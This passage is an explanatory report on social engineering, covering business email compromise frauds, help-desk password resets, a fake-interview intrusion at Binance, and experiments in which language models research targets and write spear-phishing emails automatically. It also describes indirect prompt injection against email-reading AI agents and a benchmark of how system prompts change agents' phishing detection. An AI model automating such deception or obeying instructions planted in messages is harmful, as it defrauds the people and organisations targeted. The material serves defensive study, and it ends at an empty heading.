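# Social engineering through connected systems: whether AI can automate it at scale, and whether isolation protects against it

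## What social engineering is

Social engineering means deceiving a person, or software acting for a person, into giving up access, information or money. Attackers work through whatever connects outsiders to the people inside an organisation, most often email and the telephone. In one common form, business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or colleague and redirects a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

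### One fraud from start to finish

Between August 2016 and January 2017, a group of fraudsters took $1.9 million from Appalachian State University in North Carolina. They emailed the university in the name of a real employee of Rodgers Builders, the contractor on a large project there, and asked it to update the company's bank details. The university employee who dealt with them had very little to alert them to the fraud. A few days later, the university's next payment to Rodgers went to the fraudsters.

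The attackers did most of their work before and after that email. Two accounts of the ringleader's sentencing describe what they did: construction trade publication ENR's *Scammer Who Posed as Contractors Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Previously Extradited Foreign National Sentenced for Role in Multimillion-Dollar Business Email Compromise*.

To choose a target, the group opened an account with a company that collects data on construction projects and bought details of dozens of them, including the owner, the contractor and the value of the contract. These details also gave the group much of the research it needed on the target, because they showed who would soon owe money to whom. To make contact, the group registered a web domain that differed from the builder's only by the letters "inc", and wrote from an address there under the real employee's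 name.

None of this was unusual. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Leverage Subscription-based Commercial Databases to Conduct Business Email Compromise Fraud* (2019) describes the same sequence against construction companies across North America, with attackers starting from commercial databases that cover tens of thousands of projects. When the victim is a public body, the attacker may not need to pay for the research. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Actors Targeting State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Governments* (2021) notes that transparency rules require American governments to publish much of what a fraudster wants to know, including the names of their vendors.

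The fourth stage is building trust. At Appalachian State a familiar name and a real project seem to have been enough, but other frauds take more effort. CBS News reported that in January 2021 a fraudster sent the city of Baltimore a letter and a voided cheque to move a vendor's payments to a new bank. Someone claiming to be the vendor's chief financial officer then telephoned the finance department to discuss the change, and two days later the city paid out $376,213. In a 2019 case from the FBI notice, criminals took over the mailbox of a financial coordinator in a US territory's government and sent payment instructions to 146 government bodies. Some recipients wrote back to question the new bank details. The criminals intercepted and answered those messages, and four of the bodies transferred a total of $4 million.

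The attacker then makes the request, which is usually routine. In the construction frauds, it was a direct deposit form with instructions to replace the account on file. A routine request suits the attacker because accounts staff handle real ones like it all the time.

In the last stage, the attacker has to profit from the victim's compliance. Many frauds fail here, so deceiving an employee is necessary but often not enough. Appalachian State's payment went to an accomplice's account, which investigators call a money mule account, and the group then laundered it through a series of transactions. In a Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice described a man who received nearly $395,000 in stolen house-sale proceeds in a business account he controlled and helped wire money to Spain and South Africa. Attackers need to move the money quickly because banks watch for unusual transfers. According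 to ENR, the group behind the Appalachian State fraud deceived more than 30 cities, colleges and other organizations, which tried to wire over $48 million in total. Banks and investigators stopped or recovered most of it, and prosecutors put the group's takings at $14 million.

### The vocabulary

Official definitions of social engineering vary somewhat. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the older definitions cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The current one adds gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud, and includes the phrase "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust." In all of these definitions, the victim is a person. This is becoming outdated, because some programs now read messages and act on them for their owners, and an outsider can try to mislead those programs too.

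The pretext is the false story and identity that make a request seem normal. At Appalachian State, someone posed as a builder's employee with new bank details. A channel is any route by which an outsider's message reaches a person or program inside, such as email, a phone line or a shared document. The Baltimore fraudster used two channels, and the second made the first more believable.

NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This definition fits people as well as software and network connections. An organisation's attack surface includes everyone an outsider can contact, such as an employee who answers the telephone and can change a supplier's bank details.

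Phishing is the least consistently defined of these terms. NIST's *phishing* entry lists eight definitions. The narrowest, used in NIST's current digital identity guidelines, covers only attacks that lure someone to a fake login page or similar impostor and capture what they reveal there. The email to Appalachian State was not phishing under that definition, because it involved no fake login. In everyday use, the word covers almost any deceptive message. Within that broader sense, generic phishing means sending the same message to many people, while spear phishing means writing to one person using facts about them. Voice phishing is social engineering by telephone or voice message.

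### Why the attacker needs no software flaw

Someone at the university who had the authority to change a supplier's bank details changed them, and the payment system then paid the account on file, as it was designed to. The system may have contained programming mistakes, but the fraudsters did not need to exploit them, as an intruder does in the popular picture of hacking.

The same holds when the attacker wants access instead of money. In a 2018 case from the FBI notice, employees of a county office gave up their login details in a phishing attack. The criminals used those accounts to reach the system that held direct deposit information and redirected the employees' pay. The software accepts a correct password no matter who types it. Deception can therefore be enough on its own, though an attacker can also combine it with a technical exploit, for instance by persuading someone to open an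 infected attachment.

Repairing software, the standard answer to most security problems, does not remove the threat of social engineering. The fraud is also hard to spot from inside, because the organisation's own records show an authorised employee doing ordinary work, so outsiders are often the first to notice. In two of the FBI's cases, a county lost $1.6 million and a small city lost about $3 million, and each discovered the fraud because the real contractor asked where its money was. Criminals had taken over the email account of the county's vendor and sent the false instructions from it, so even a careful check of the sender's address would not have revealed the fraud.

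### From the telephone to the mass mailing and back to the single target

Social engineering is older than email. Its best-known early practitioner, Kevin Mitnick, testified to a US Senate committee in March 2000, six weeks after leaving federal prison, where he had served almost five years for wire and computer fraud. He had got into Motorola by telephone. The company protected remote access with a device whose pass code changed every 60 seconds, which was meant to make stolen codes useless. Each time Mitnick wanted to connect, he rang the operations centre and asked for the current code, and the staff read it out. He then persuaded employees to enable an account for him, and got an engineer to reveal his password by posing as a colleague and pretending to have a form on which the engineer had written it.

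In his spoken testimony, which PBS published in part, Mitnick said he had breached the US tax and social security agencies with the same techniques before 1992. He called the millions that companies spend on firewalls and encryption "money wasted" because none of it addresses the people who use the systems. That goes too far, since a firewall stops many attacks that don't involve deception. But the Motorola case supports his narrower point about people, because the device generated its codes correctly throughout.

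These attacks were persuasive, and they were slow. Mitnick had to make every call himself and adjust his story to whoever picked up.

The opposite approach began on America Online (AOL), the largest American online service of the mid-1990s. Rekouche describes it first-hand in *Early Phishing* (2011). In 1994, when he was 16, he and a few other teenagers posed as AOL billing staff and sent private messages to new users asking them to confirm their passwords. They did this by hand, and AOL usually closed the offending account within five minutes. In January 1995, Rekouche's program AOHell began sending the messages automatically, which let a user reach 200 to 300 people in those five minutes. The group had called the trick "fishing", and Rekouche changed the spelling to "phishing".

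AOHell automated the delivery of messages. It sent every target in a batch the same text and logged the replies without answering them. Rekouche attributes the high success rate largely to the targets, many of whom had been online for only a few minutes in their lives and had received little or no warning from AOL. He thinks the program spread mainly because it took no skill to use, which let a very large number of people who would never otherwise have tried to steal passwords do so competently by pressing a few buttons. Dozens of imitations existed by September 1995. From the early 2000s organised criminals took over, and a single campaign could go to millions of people.

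Business email compromise returned to Mitnick's method, in which the attacker chooses a victim, researches a pretext and makes a request that fits the victim's job. Reported losses rose from $1.2 billion in 2018 to $2.9 billion in 2023, according to FBI figures quoted by ENR. Generic phishing continued, and the two now share tools. The FBI noted in 2021 that criminals with minimal technical skills could buy ready-made phishing kits.

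### Cheap and generic, or convincing and slow

Throughout, attackers faced a trade-off that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. The most advanced spear phishing requires skilled people to choose a worthwhile target, study that person's social and professional contacts, and write a message that is plausible in that context. Generic phishing requires none of this work, but its success rate is very low, so it is profitable only because a campaign reaches so many people.

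An attack on one person is worth making only if its chance of success multiplied by the amount a success brings in is greater than its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that research and writing cost an attacker $50 of labour per target and that one target in twenty pays. Each target who pays must then yield more than $1,000 for the attacker to profit, so people with less to lose will get only generic mailings. If the cost falls to five cents and the success rate stays the same, the threshold drops to one dollar, and nearly everyone becomes worth a personal approach.

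So the price of skilled labour has, by accident, protected ordinary people and small organisations from the more convincing kind of attack. This protection was never complete, as the construction frauds show. The attackers could find much of the information they needed in a database, and payments of over a million dollars justified a lot of work to find the rest.

The generic kind can also harm organisations. In the 2020 fiscal year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent more than 40,000 test emails to state and local government bodies, and the FBI reports that 13.6% of recipients opened the link. That figure does not measure how many people would have gone on to lose anything, and the Appalachian State fraud did not require a click.

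In 2018, Brundage and colleagues forecast that AI would ease the trade-off. They argued that if software could do the research and writing, more people could mount spear phishing attacks, perhaps without even speaking the victim's language, and attackers could be less selective about their targets. Most of the systems they were describing did not yet exist.

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, and chatbots are built on language models. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web, reading mail, sending messages or running programs. An attacker can now use an agent for tasks that used to need a patient human. If a company connects an agent to its own mailboxes, outsiders can try to deceive the agent as well as the company's staff.

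The first question, then, is whether AI really removes the trade-off, at every stage of the attack or only at some. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023)

 left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the technology. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that against a group of about 5,000 people, AI spear phishing would already earn more than human experts could.

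The second question is how a defender should respond. One option is to cut channels, so that fewer outsiders can reach anyone who matters. Mitnick ranked stand-alone computers as the least vulnerable and internet-connected ones as the most, though an ordinary telephone line was enough for him to deceive staff at Motorola. Another option is to keep the channels and check what comes through them. Mitnick considered these checks the weak link in practice, because staff confirmed identities by means that an impostor could fake. A third is to assume that someone will eventually be deceived, and limit what that person can do.

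## How communication channels let attackers in

Every message carries some evidence of who sent it, such as an address, a phone number, a voice or a face. This evidence usually proves less than the recipient assumes, and social engineering depends on that misplaced trust. Channels differ in how much misplaced trust they allow and what an attacker can gain from it.

### What each channel proves

| Channel | What it proves about the sender | What the recipient wrongly infers | What an attacker can gain |
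|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The sender can send from that domain or mailbox | The person named in the message wrote it | Passwords, changed bank details, an opened attachment |
| Text message | Very little, because senders can often choose the name or number that appears | The bank or delivery firm named at the top sent it | Passwords, card details, one-time codes |
| Telephone | Someone is on the line | The caller works where the displayed number suggests | Codes read aloud, approved payments, remote control of a computer |
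| Workplace chat | Someone is logged in to an account, sometimes one outside the company | A colleague is writing | Files, login approvals, introductions to other staff |
| Video call | The caller can show a moving face and a voice | The person on screen is present and genuine | Large payments, trust to draw on later |
| Help desk | The caller knows some facts about an employee | The caller is that employee | A new password, or a new phone registered for login codes |
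| Job interview | The recruiter has a profile on a job site | The employer exists and its tasks are safe | A program run on a work computer, details about colleagues |

Mail servers use standards called SPF and DKIM to check whether a domain's owner authorised a message sent from it, which makes it hard for a stranger to send email from a google.com address. These checks do not test whether the domain belongs to the company the reader has in mind, so messages from the lookalike domain in the Appalachian State fraud could have passed. Messages from a supplier's hijacked mailbox could also pass.

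Phone networks offer weaker evidence of who is making contact. In many countries a sender can set the name that appears above a text message, and because phones group texts by that name, a fake bank message can appear directly beneath the bank's real ones. A phone call also pressures people to reply while the caller waits, whereas they could leave an odd email for an hour and ask a colleague about it. People used to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, but voice cloning has made that unsafe.

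Staff tend to trust messages in workplace chat because they think of it as internal. An attacker who takes over an employee's account immediately benefits from that trust. Many companies also let outsiders start chats with staff, and outsiders can choose display names that suggest they work in IT.

Help desks and job interviews both run over the telephone, chat or video, but they have their own rows because the usual roles change. Help desk staff are there to get locked-out colleagues working again, so they expect calls from people who can't log in. A job candidate wants to please the interviewer and expects a stranger to set an unfamiliar task. A fake applicant can also deceive an employer to get a job and the access that comes with it.

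A message on a second channel does not confirm the first if the same person is behind both. A call that follows a letter, as in the Baltimore fraud, can still feel like independent confirmation.

### Four routes from message to loss

A convincing message is worth nothing to an attacker until the recipient does something. What the recipient does decides which protections still work.

**An attacker can steal a password with an imitation login page.** The message links to the page, which records the name and password the victim types. The message itself doesn't have to ask for anything secret. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) describes emails that invite the reader to look at updated meeting notes. The link opens what seems to be a Microsoft 365 login screen, and the reader signs in because people sign in to shared documents all the time. The attacker can then use the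 password on the genuine service, immediately or later, or sell it.

Many services require a one-time code as well as a password, which makes stolen passwords less useful. The code typically comes from the user's phone and soon expires. An attacker can get round this with a fake login page that immediately relays whatever the victim enters to the real site. After the victim enters a password, the real site prompts for a code. The fake page prompts the victim for the same code and relays it before it expires. The real site then issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in from one page to the next. The attacker keeps the token and can use the account until the token expires or someone cancels it.

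The code in this exchange is correct. It shows that someone with the employee's phone is taking part in the login, but not which site the employee typed the code into. Mitnick exploited the same weakness at Motorola by telephone. Phishing-resistant login prevents this attack because it ties the secret to the genuine site's address and the user has nothing to type.

**Attackers can persuade a help desk to reset an account.** Employees lose their phones and forget their passwords, so every organisation needs a way to let them back in. An attacker who poses as one of them can ask the help desk to issue a new password or send login codes to a different phone. The impersonated employee receives no message and makes no mistake, and may learn of the attack only when a login stops working. Better passwords and codes don't help, because the reset replaces them.

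**The victim makes a payment willingly.** In this route, used in the Appalachian State fraud, the attacker doesn't have to enter a system, so login protection helps only if the attacker needs to take over a mailbox to make the request believable. The damage is limited because the attacker gets only the sum in that payment and has to return for more. An attacker who gains access to an account can look for other things to take, so a password reset can cost far more than a misdirected invoice.

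### The attacks on British retailers in 2025

In April 2025 intruders got into the systems of Marks and Spencer (M&S), the British food and clothing retailer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of MPs on 8 July that they first got in on 17 April by impersonating a particular person, whose details they had, and that the entry involved a third party. He said little about the exchange itself. The Co-op, a grocery and services group attacked in the same month, told the committee that the attacker had impersonated an employee and got that employee's account reset.

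M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. In May it estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit for the year by around £300 million, before insurance and other savings. The intruders also stole customers' personal data, including contact details and dates of birth. At the Co-op, they copied the data of all 6.5 million members.

The password reset gave the intruders only one working account, and they still had to get from there to the systems the business depended on. The retailers' losses therefore resulted from both the deception and how far the intruders could get afterwards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre addressed the deception in its advice that May, urging organisations to review how help desks confirm a caller's identity before resetting a password, especially for accounts with broad privileges.

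These attackers needed personal details and a believable manner, which were enough to get through the procedure used by the person they were talking to. No public evidence suggests that they needed AI.

### When the recipient is software

Companies now connect language models to their mailboxes to summarise conversations and draft replies, and some let these agents act on messages without human approval. An outsider can mislead such an agent in two different ways.

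One way to attack an AI agent that reads email is to plant an instruction in a message. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the email's text as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish which words carry authority. If the email contains a sentence directing the agent to forward a file, the agent may forward it, whereas a person would probably just find the sentence strange. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Litvak credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating in 2023 that it can take control of a model without the user knowing, and Debenedetti and colleagues with showing in 2024 that it also works on agents equipped with email and calendar tools.

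The other way is to send the agent an ordinary phishing email, written to fool a human, and rely on the agent to misjudge it. To measure how often this happens, Litvak built a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate. The phishing emails use real malicious links from public threat feeds, with text written by a Google model. For each email, the agent had to decide on its own whether to follow the link or block it.

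Litvak ran 11 models through this test under 10 different system prompts, which makes 220,000 decisions. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a company gives a model about its role and priorities, and users normally don't see it. Six of the ten prompts ranged from very cautious to very permissive. Averaged across the models, they produced these results:

| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
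|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instruction | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

None of these prompts would be practical in an office. The most cautious one stopped nearly all the phishing but also more than half of the real mail, and staff would soon switch off an agent that did that.

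The widest variation within a single model came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It let through under 1% of the phishing emails with the security prompt and 97% with the efficiency prompt. The 97% is one model's result at the permissive end of a range that Litvak designed to include extremes, and the average for the same prompt was 55%. The paper inconsistently attributes failure rates above 97% to "adversarially optimized" prompts in one place and calls the efficiency prompt "a natural default" in another. The second description fits better, because the prompt cast the agent as an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays, and a manager could easily write that without thinking about security.

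Litvak then tried to write better prompts. The most successful one told the agent to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. Much of the improvement came from the benchmark's choice of emails, though. The two domains matched in 98.4% of its legitimate emails, whereas people in real offices often send links to Google Docs or Zoom. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails whose domains did not match, the model blocked 72.

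The rule also fails when an attacker registers a domain, for about $10 a year, and uses it both to send the email and to host the false page. The benchmark included 73 such emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of them. Across all 11 models, the rule caught 43%, while the minimal prompt, which didn't mention domains, caught 81%. The models had followed the rule correctly. Litvak examined 281 of their longer explanations for approving these emails, and 98% cited the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy. People make the same mistake when they treat control of an email address as proof that the sender is honest.

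Telling the agents that they could override the rule when something else looked wrong helped most of them, though several then blocked a third or more of the legitimate mail. It did little against the hardest cases. Litvak took ten emails that had already got past three models under this prompt and ran them again, and nine, nine and seven got through. This mostly shows that the failures were repeatable. They happened because an email's text doesn't reveal how old a domain is or whether the company has ever dealt with the sender. Rewording the prompt can't supply those facts, so an agent would have to look them up.

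These percentages are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform. Litvak left out slower reasoning models as too expensive for sorting email, newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and a well-built agent would have access to sender records and link scanners. Litvak compares the results with human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% in phishing simulations, but those people judged different emails, and the benchmark favoured links that are hard to recognise as malicious.

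The dependence on configuration is more likely to last, and it changes an organisation's risk. A phishing email that fools one employee will often fail with the next, because employees vary. If a company runs the same agent and system prompt across 5,000 mailboxes, an email that works in one mailbox will probably work in all of them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, suggested that the attacker had got in through one engineer's laptop. On 3 November the company published a longer report, which showed that the laptop was a small part of an operation that had begun in June. Muncaster (2026) summarises the report in detail in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. The report refers to three employees as Engineers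 A, B and C.

Engineer A worked on the systems that run Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. In June he clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software on Apple computers. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, he had been trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were, and a company can do little about outsiders knowing that.

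In September, an attacker posing as a project director contacted Engineer B on a genuine job-hunting site, where his profile showed that he worked for Binance. In the first interview, a supposed human resources representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to gain his trust. Near the end of the second, the interviewer told him to download an assignment onto his work computer. When he set up the assignment, code hidden in it ran, evaded the computer's security software and replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that took commands from the attackers.

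This was a fifth route to loss, in which the victim runs the attacker's program. Programmers applying for jobs expect coding tests, so the request looked routine, as did the change of bank details at Appalachian State.

On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of Engineers A and C. Engineer A's computer held a token that let anyone who had it deploy new software. Nine days later the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used credentials stolen from Engineer A, and ran a script against the service that authorises transfers. In four minutes they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. They also took other currencies.

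The FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea has denied this (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance said it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, but a single theft of $6.3 billion makes up for many failed attempts.

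The most visible automation came after the theft. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder publicly described the laundering as probably automated with people overseeing it, and nothing he told Greig's publication suggested that an AI agent was in charge. Exchanges and investigators had still frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion by 3 November, Constantin reports.

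How much AI contributed to the deception is less clear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal argues that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim. He says the other elements were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that none of them required a model.

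Binance disagrees about the recruiters, calling their methods more advanced and deceptive than earlier social engineering. Both parties have a stake in the question. A company explaining a record loss would like its attackers to seem exceptional, and Segal runs Cybore, which sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on Zoom calls. The published facts support Segal's view better, since human fraudsters could have carried out each step he names.

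The attackers didn't need AI, but they may have used it. Landymore raises the possibility that they fabricated the photos and videos with AI, and Binance's report doesn't settle whether they did. Accounts of the later interview also differ. Muncaster quotes Binance as saying it took place in "a popular social chat app", Landymore says it was conducted over text, and Constantin describes a video call with the supposed chief executive. The difference matters because impersonating a chief executive over text takes much less preparation than doing so on video.

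The published accounts are also vague about what the attackers did with the AI tool. The attackers may have given it text that it treated as instructions (prompt injection), or they may have just used it from Engineer B's computer, with whatever permissions he had. Binance says it has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation. So the theft is not a proven case of someone deceiving an AI agent. It does show the danger of connecting a tool to many employees' computers, because an attacker who reached one of them could use the tool to reach others.

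Segal doubts that training could have saved Engineer B. Coding interviews consist of building something and running it with other people's software, and a fake employer can have a website and plausible staff profiles. He therefore says "anyone offering a reliable tell is guessing". He thinks candidates should run such code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer deleted after use. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, puts more of the responsibility on employers to control what staff can download and run. He concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without interfering with the developers' work.

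The job interview also helps an attacker because an employee who starts to suspect the assignment can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job on a company computer. Segal says he has no information that this happened at Binance, but the incentive to stay quiet exists at any employer. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

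## Researching targets and writing to them automatically

Much of the labour that made spear phishing expensive went into researching each target and writing a message to suit them. Language models can now do both for a few cents per target, but how well they do them is less clear. In two experiments that counted real clicks, about 10% of recipients opened the link in one and 54% in the other.

### From an email address to a finished message

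Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security, 2026), describe an automated system that they built and tested on the staff of a German university. The system needs only an email address to begin. A program searches the web for the address and downloads the first five results, such as a staff profile or a departmental listing. A language model extracts the information about the target from each page, since a page may list many other people. Another model combines the extracts into a short profile covering the person's name, work, interests and institutions.

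The message also needs a believable sender. The researchers made up a list of people with plausible academic jobs, connected with activities such as conferences, training courses and international exchanges. A model picks the sender most likely to interest the target and writes a short email in that person's name that includes a link. A chemist might get an invitation to a chemistry conference, and an administrator might get an offer of training.

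The process can run without human editing, so mistakes carry through to the finished email. If a model confuses the target with someone of the same name, the email will be about the wrong person. Czybik and colleagues found that some profiles combined details of similarly named people and others were too general to be much use. For ethical reasons, they read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

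In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent more freedom in researching targets. The agent searched the web, read what it found and searched again if it needed more, usually stopping after two to five sources. A model then wrote the email from the resulting profile.

People still had to build both systems, write the models' instructions and set up domains to send from. But they did most of this work once, whereas a human researcher has to start again with every target.

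Before these experiments, the main evidence was that language models could write the messages. Czybik and colleagues recount that in 2023 Julian Hazell used language models to write personal messages to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages. He did not send them, so nobody learned whether they would have worked.

### The experiment on 7,741 university staff

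The German university was TU Braunschweig, and the experiment covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. It was part of the university's regular phishing training. A week before the first message, everyone received a notice that an exercise was coming, without the exact timing. The notice included links to training material and an instruction to delete suspicious emails without clicking. The test messages went out during working hours over two weeks.

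The university set its spam filter to let the messages through, so the results measure only how people responded. In a separate check, the university's filters flagged one of 3,949 messages. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise. The researchers counted clicks without recording who clicked.

They found public pages for 4,010 of the employees. Of these, 3,310 received spear phishing written by AI. Another 100, chosen at random, received spear phishing written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them. The researcher used the same public information and invented senders as the models.

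Everyone else received one of two generic messages. One was a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, which the researchers adapted from a template used in earlier training exercises. The other was an invitation to a survey about communication within the university. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three versions of this invitation, and the researchers chose the best.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate among those delivered |
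|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Hand-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Hand-written generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing, based on 330 clicks from 3,310 messages sent. They calculate the other three rates from messages delivered, which would make the AI spear phishing rate 10.4%.

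Their claim that personalisation almost tripled the click rate is more doubtful. Most recipients of the generic messages had no public pages, and people without public pages clicked less often even when they got the same generic message. To account for this, the researchers sent generic messages to 600 people who did have public pages. As a share of all messages sent, the click rate in that group was 6.0% for the AI's generic messages and 4.7% for the hand-written ones, compared with 10.0% for AI spear phishing. Personalisation therefore nearly doubled the click rate among comparable people. The paper's multiple of 2.74 also appears to include the hand-written spear phishing, which raises the average.

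Some of the remaining advantage may come from novelty. The password reset closely resembled messages from the university's 2024 exercises, which had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so many employees had probably seen the trick before. They had less practice with a friendly invitation that mentioned their own field.

The hand-written spear phishing did much better than the AI's, but it drew only 24 clicks, so its true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. Even a 17% rate is well above the AI's 10.4%, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. However, only one expert wrote the messages by hand, and another might have done better or worse.

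The program's advantage was its low cost. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on searches and estimated the cost of renting a graphics processor for 50 hours at about $100. That covered messages to all 4,010 people with public pages, at about $0.03 each. At that rate, the 330 clicks cost about $0.30 each. Each message took about 45 seconds on the single processor, and more processors would have shortened the job. Writing the messages by hand, at seven minutes each, would have taken nearly 470 hours. These figures leave out the time the researchers spent building the system, but once it is built, each extra target costs little.

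### Why people with the most public information clicked least

In Braunschweig, people seemed harder to deceive when an attacker could read more about them, the opposite of what one might expect. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public pages into three groups of similar size, according to the length of the profile the model had written about them. The people with the longest profiles clicked on AI spear phishing about half as often as the others.

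| Length of profile | Clicks on AI spear phishing | Clicks on generic phishing, both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

The researchers blame the models, based on a comparison of the wording at each step. When a model had little material, it reused the few facts it had, and the email was short and stayed close to something true about the recipient. When a model had a lot of material, it paraphrased more, and the email tended to drift from the profile. Among emails based on long profiles, 70% shared few or none of the profile's most common words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

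Those differences are small for an effect that halved the click rate. Another possible explanation is that people with a large public presence are more careful. The generic messages are a rough check on this, because everyone received the same text. People with long profiles clicked on them exactly as often as people with short profiles. The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them of a generally more cautious group. Personalisation also gained the attacker almost nothing against people with long profiles, who clicked on 6.3% of the personal messages and 5.5% of the generic ones.

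The recipients may still have differed in a way that mattered only for the personal messages. An academic with many publications probably gets plenty of dubious conference invitations and requests to collaborate, which were typical subjects of the AI's emails, and so would have had more practice at ignoring them. A long profile also gives a model more chances to include a mistake that the recipient will notice. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

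Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations publish fewer unnecessary personal details, but their results give this advice only limited support. An employee who shortened a long public profile would have moved into a group that clicked more often. Having no public pages at all did protect people from this particular program, but a university can hardly hide its staff from the students and colleagues who need to reach them.

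### The experiment in which AI matched the experts

Heiding and colleagues published their results in 2026 but ran the experiment with models from 2024. (The 2024 paper that estimated the profits of AI spear phishing was an earlier version of the same work.) They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or click tracking.

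The researchers then divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25:

| Message | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control: ordinary spam, slightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The agent produced a correct and sufficiently detailed profile of the target in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described someone else. The researchers graded these profiles themselves, and the participants had made the search easier by supplying their affiliation and field. An attacker starting with only a common name would probably make more mistakes.

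Human corrections made little difference. Two of the researchers could change the profile or the message before the message went out. They corrected 8% of the profiles and edited 48% of the messages, but most of the edits changed only a word or two. They also reviewed the messages that had gone out without human help and noted what they would have changed. Across both AI groups, they found nothing to change in 71% of the messages, compared with 25% in a similar exercise in 2023.

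Participants also explained why they trusted or suspected the message. About 40% of those who received an AI-written message said the personal details made it more believable, compared with about 20% of the expert group and nobody in the control group. The researchers categorized these answers through discussion and did not formally check whether others would categorize them the same way.

The equal scores for AI and human experts have attracted the most attention, but they are weaker evidence than they look because each of the three high rates represents only 13 or 14 clicks. This was enough to show that these messages did far better than the control, but not that they were equally good. The results are compatible with the AI being over 25 percentage points better or worse than the experts.

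The experts wrote one email and sent it to the whole group, changing only the recipient's name, so their message was also less personal than the label suggests. It invited the reader to join a multidisciplinary research project and appeared to come from a respected researcher at a leading university. This suited a group of students and academics, because almost any of them could see a place for themselves in the project. The experiment therefore compared individually researched AI messages with a single good template, not with messages from an expert who had read about each target.

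A formatting mistake may also have inflated the experts' score. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could easily be chance, but if the mistake did increase clicks, the experts' true score was closer to 38% than 54%, and the AI did better than they did.

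The Braunschweig experiment tested parity more directly, since its one human expert researched and wrote to each person individually, and the AI did clearly worse. But the researchers used small models on their own machines because of the university's privacy rules and their own assumptions about attackers. Heiding and colleagues used much stronger commercial models, which did about as well as a template. Neither experiment establishes how those stronger models would compare with an expert who researches and writes to each target individually.

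### Why the click rates differ so much

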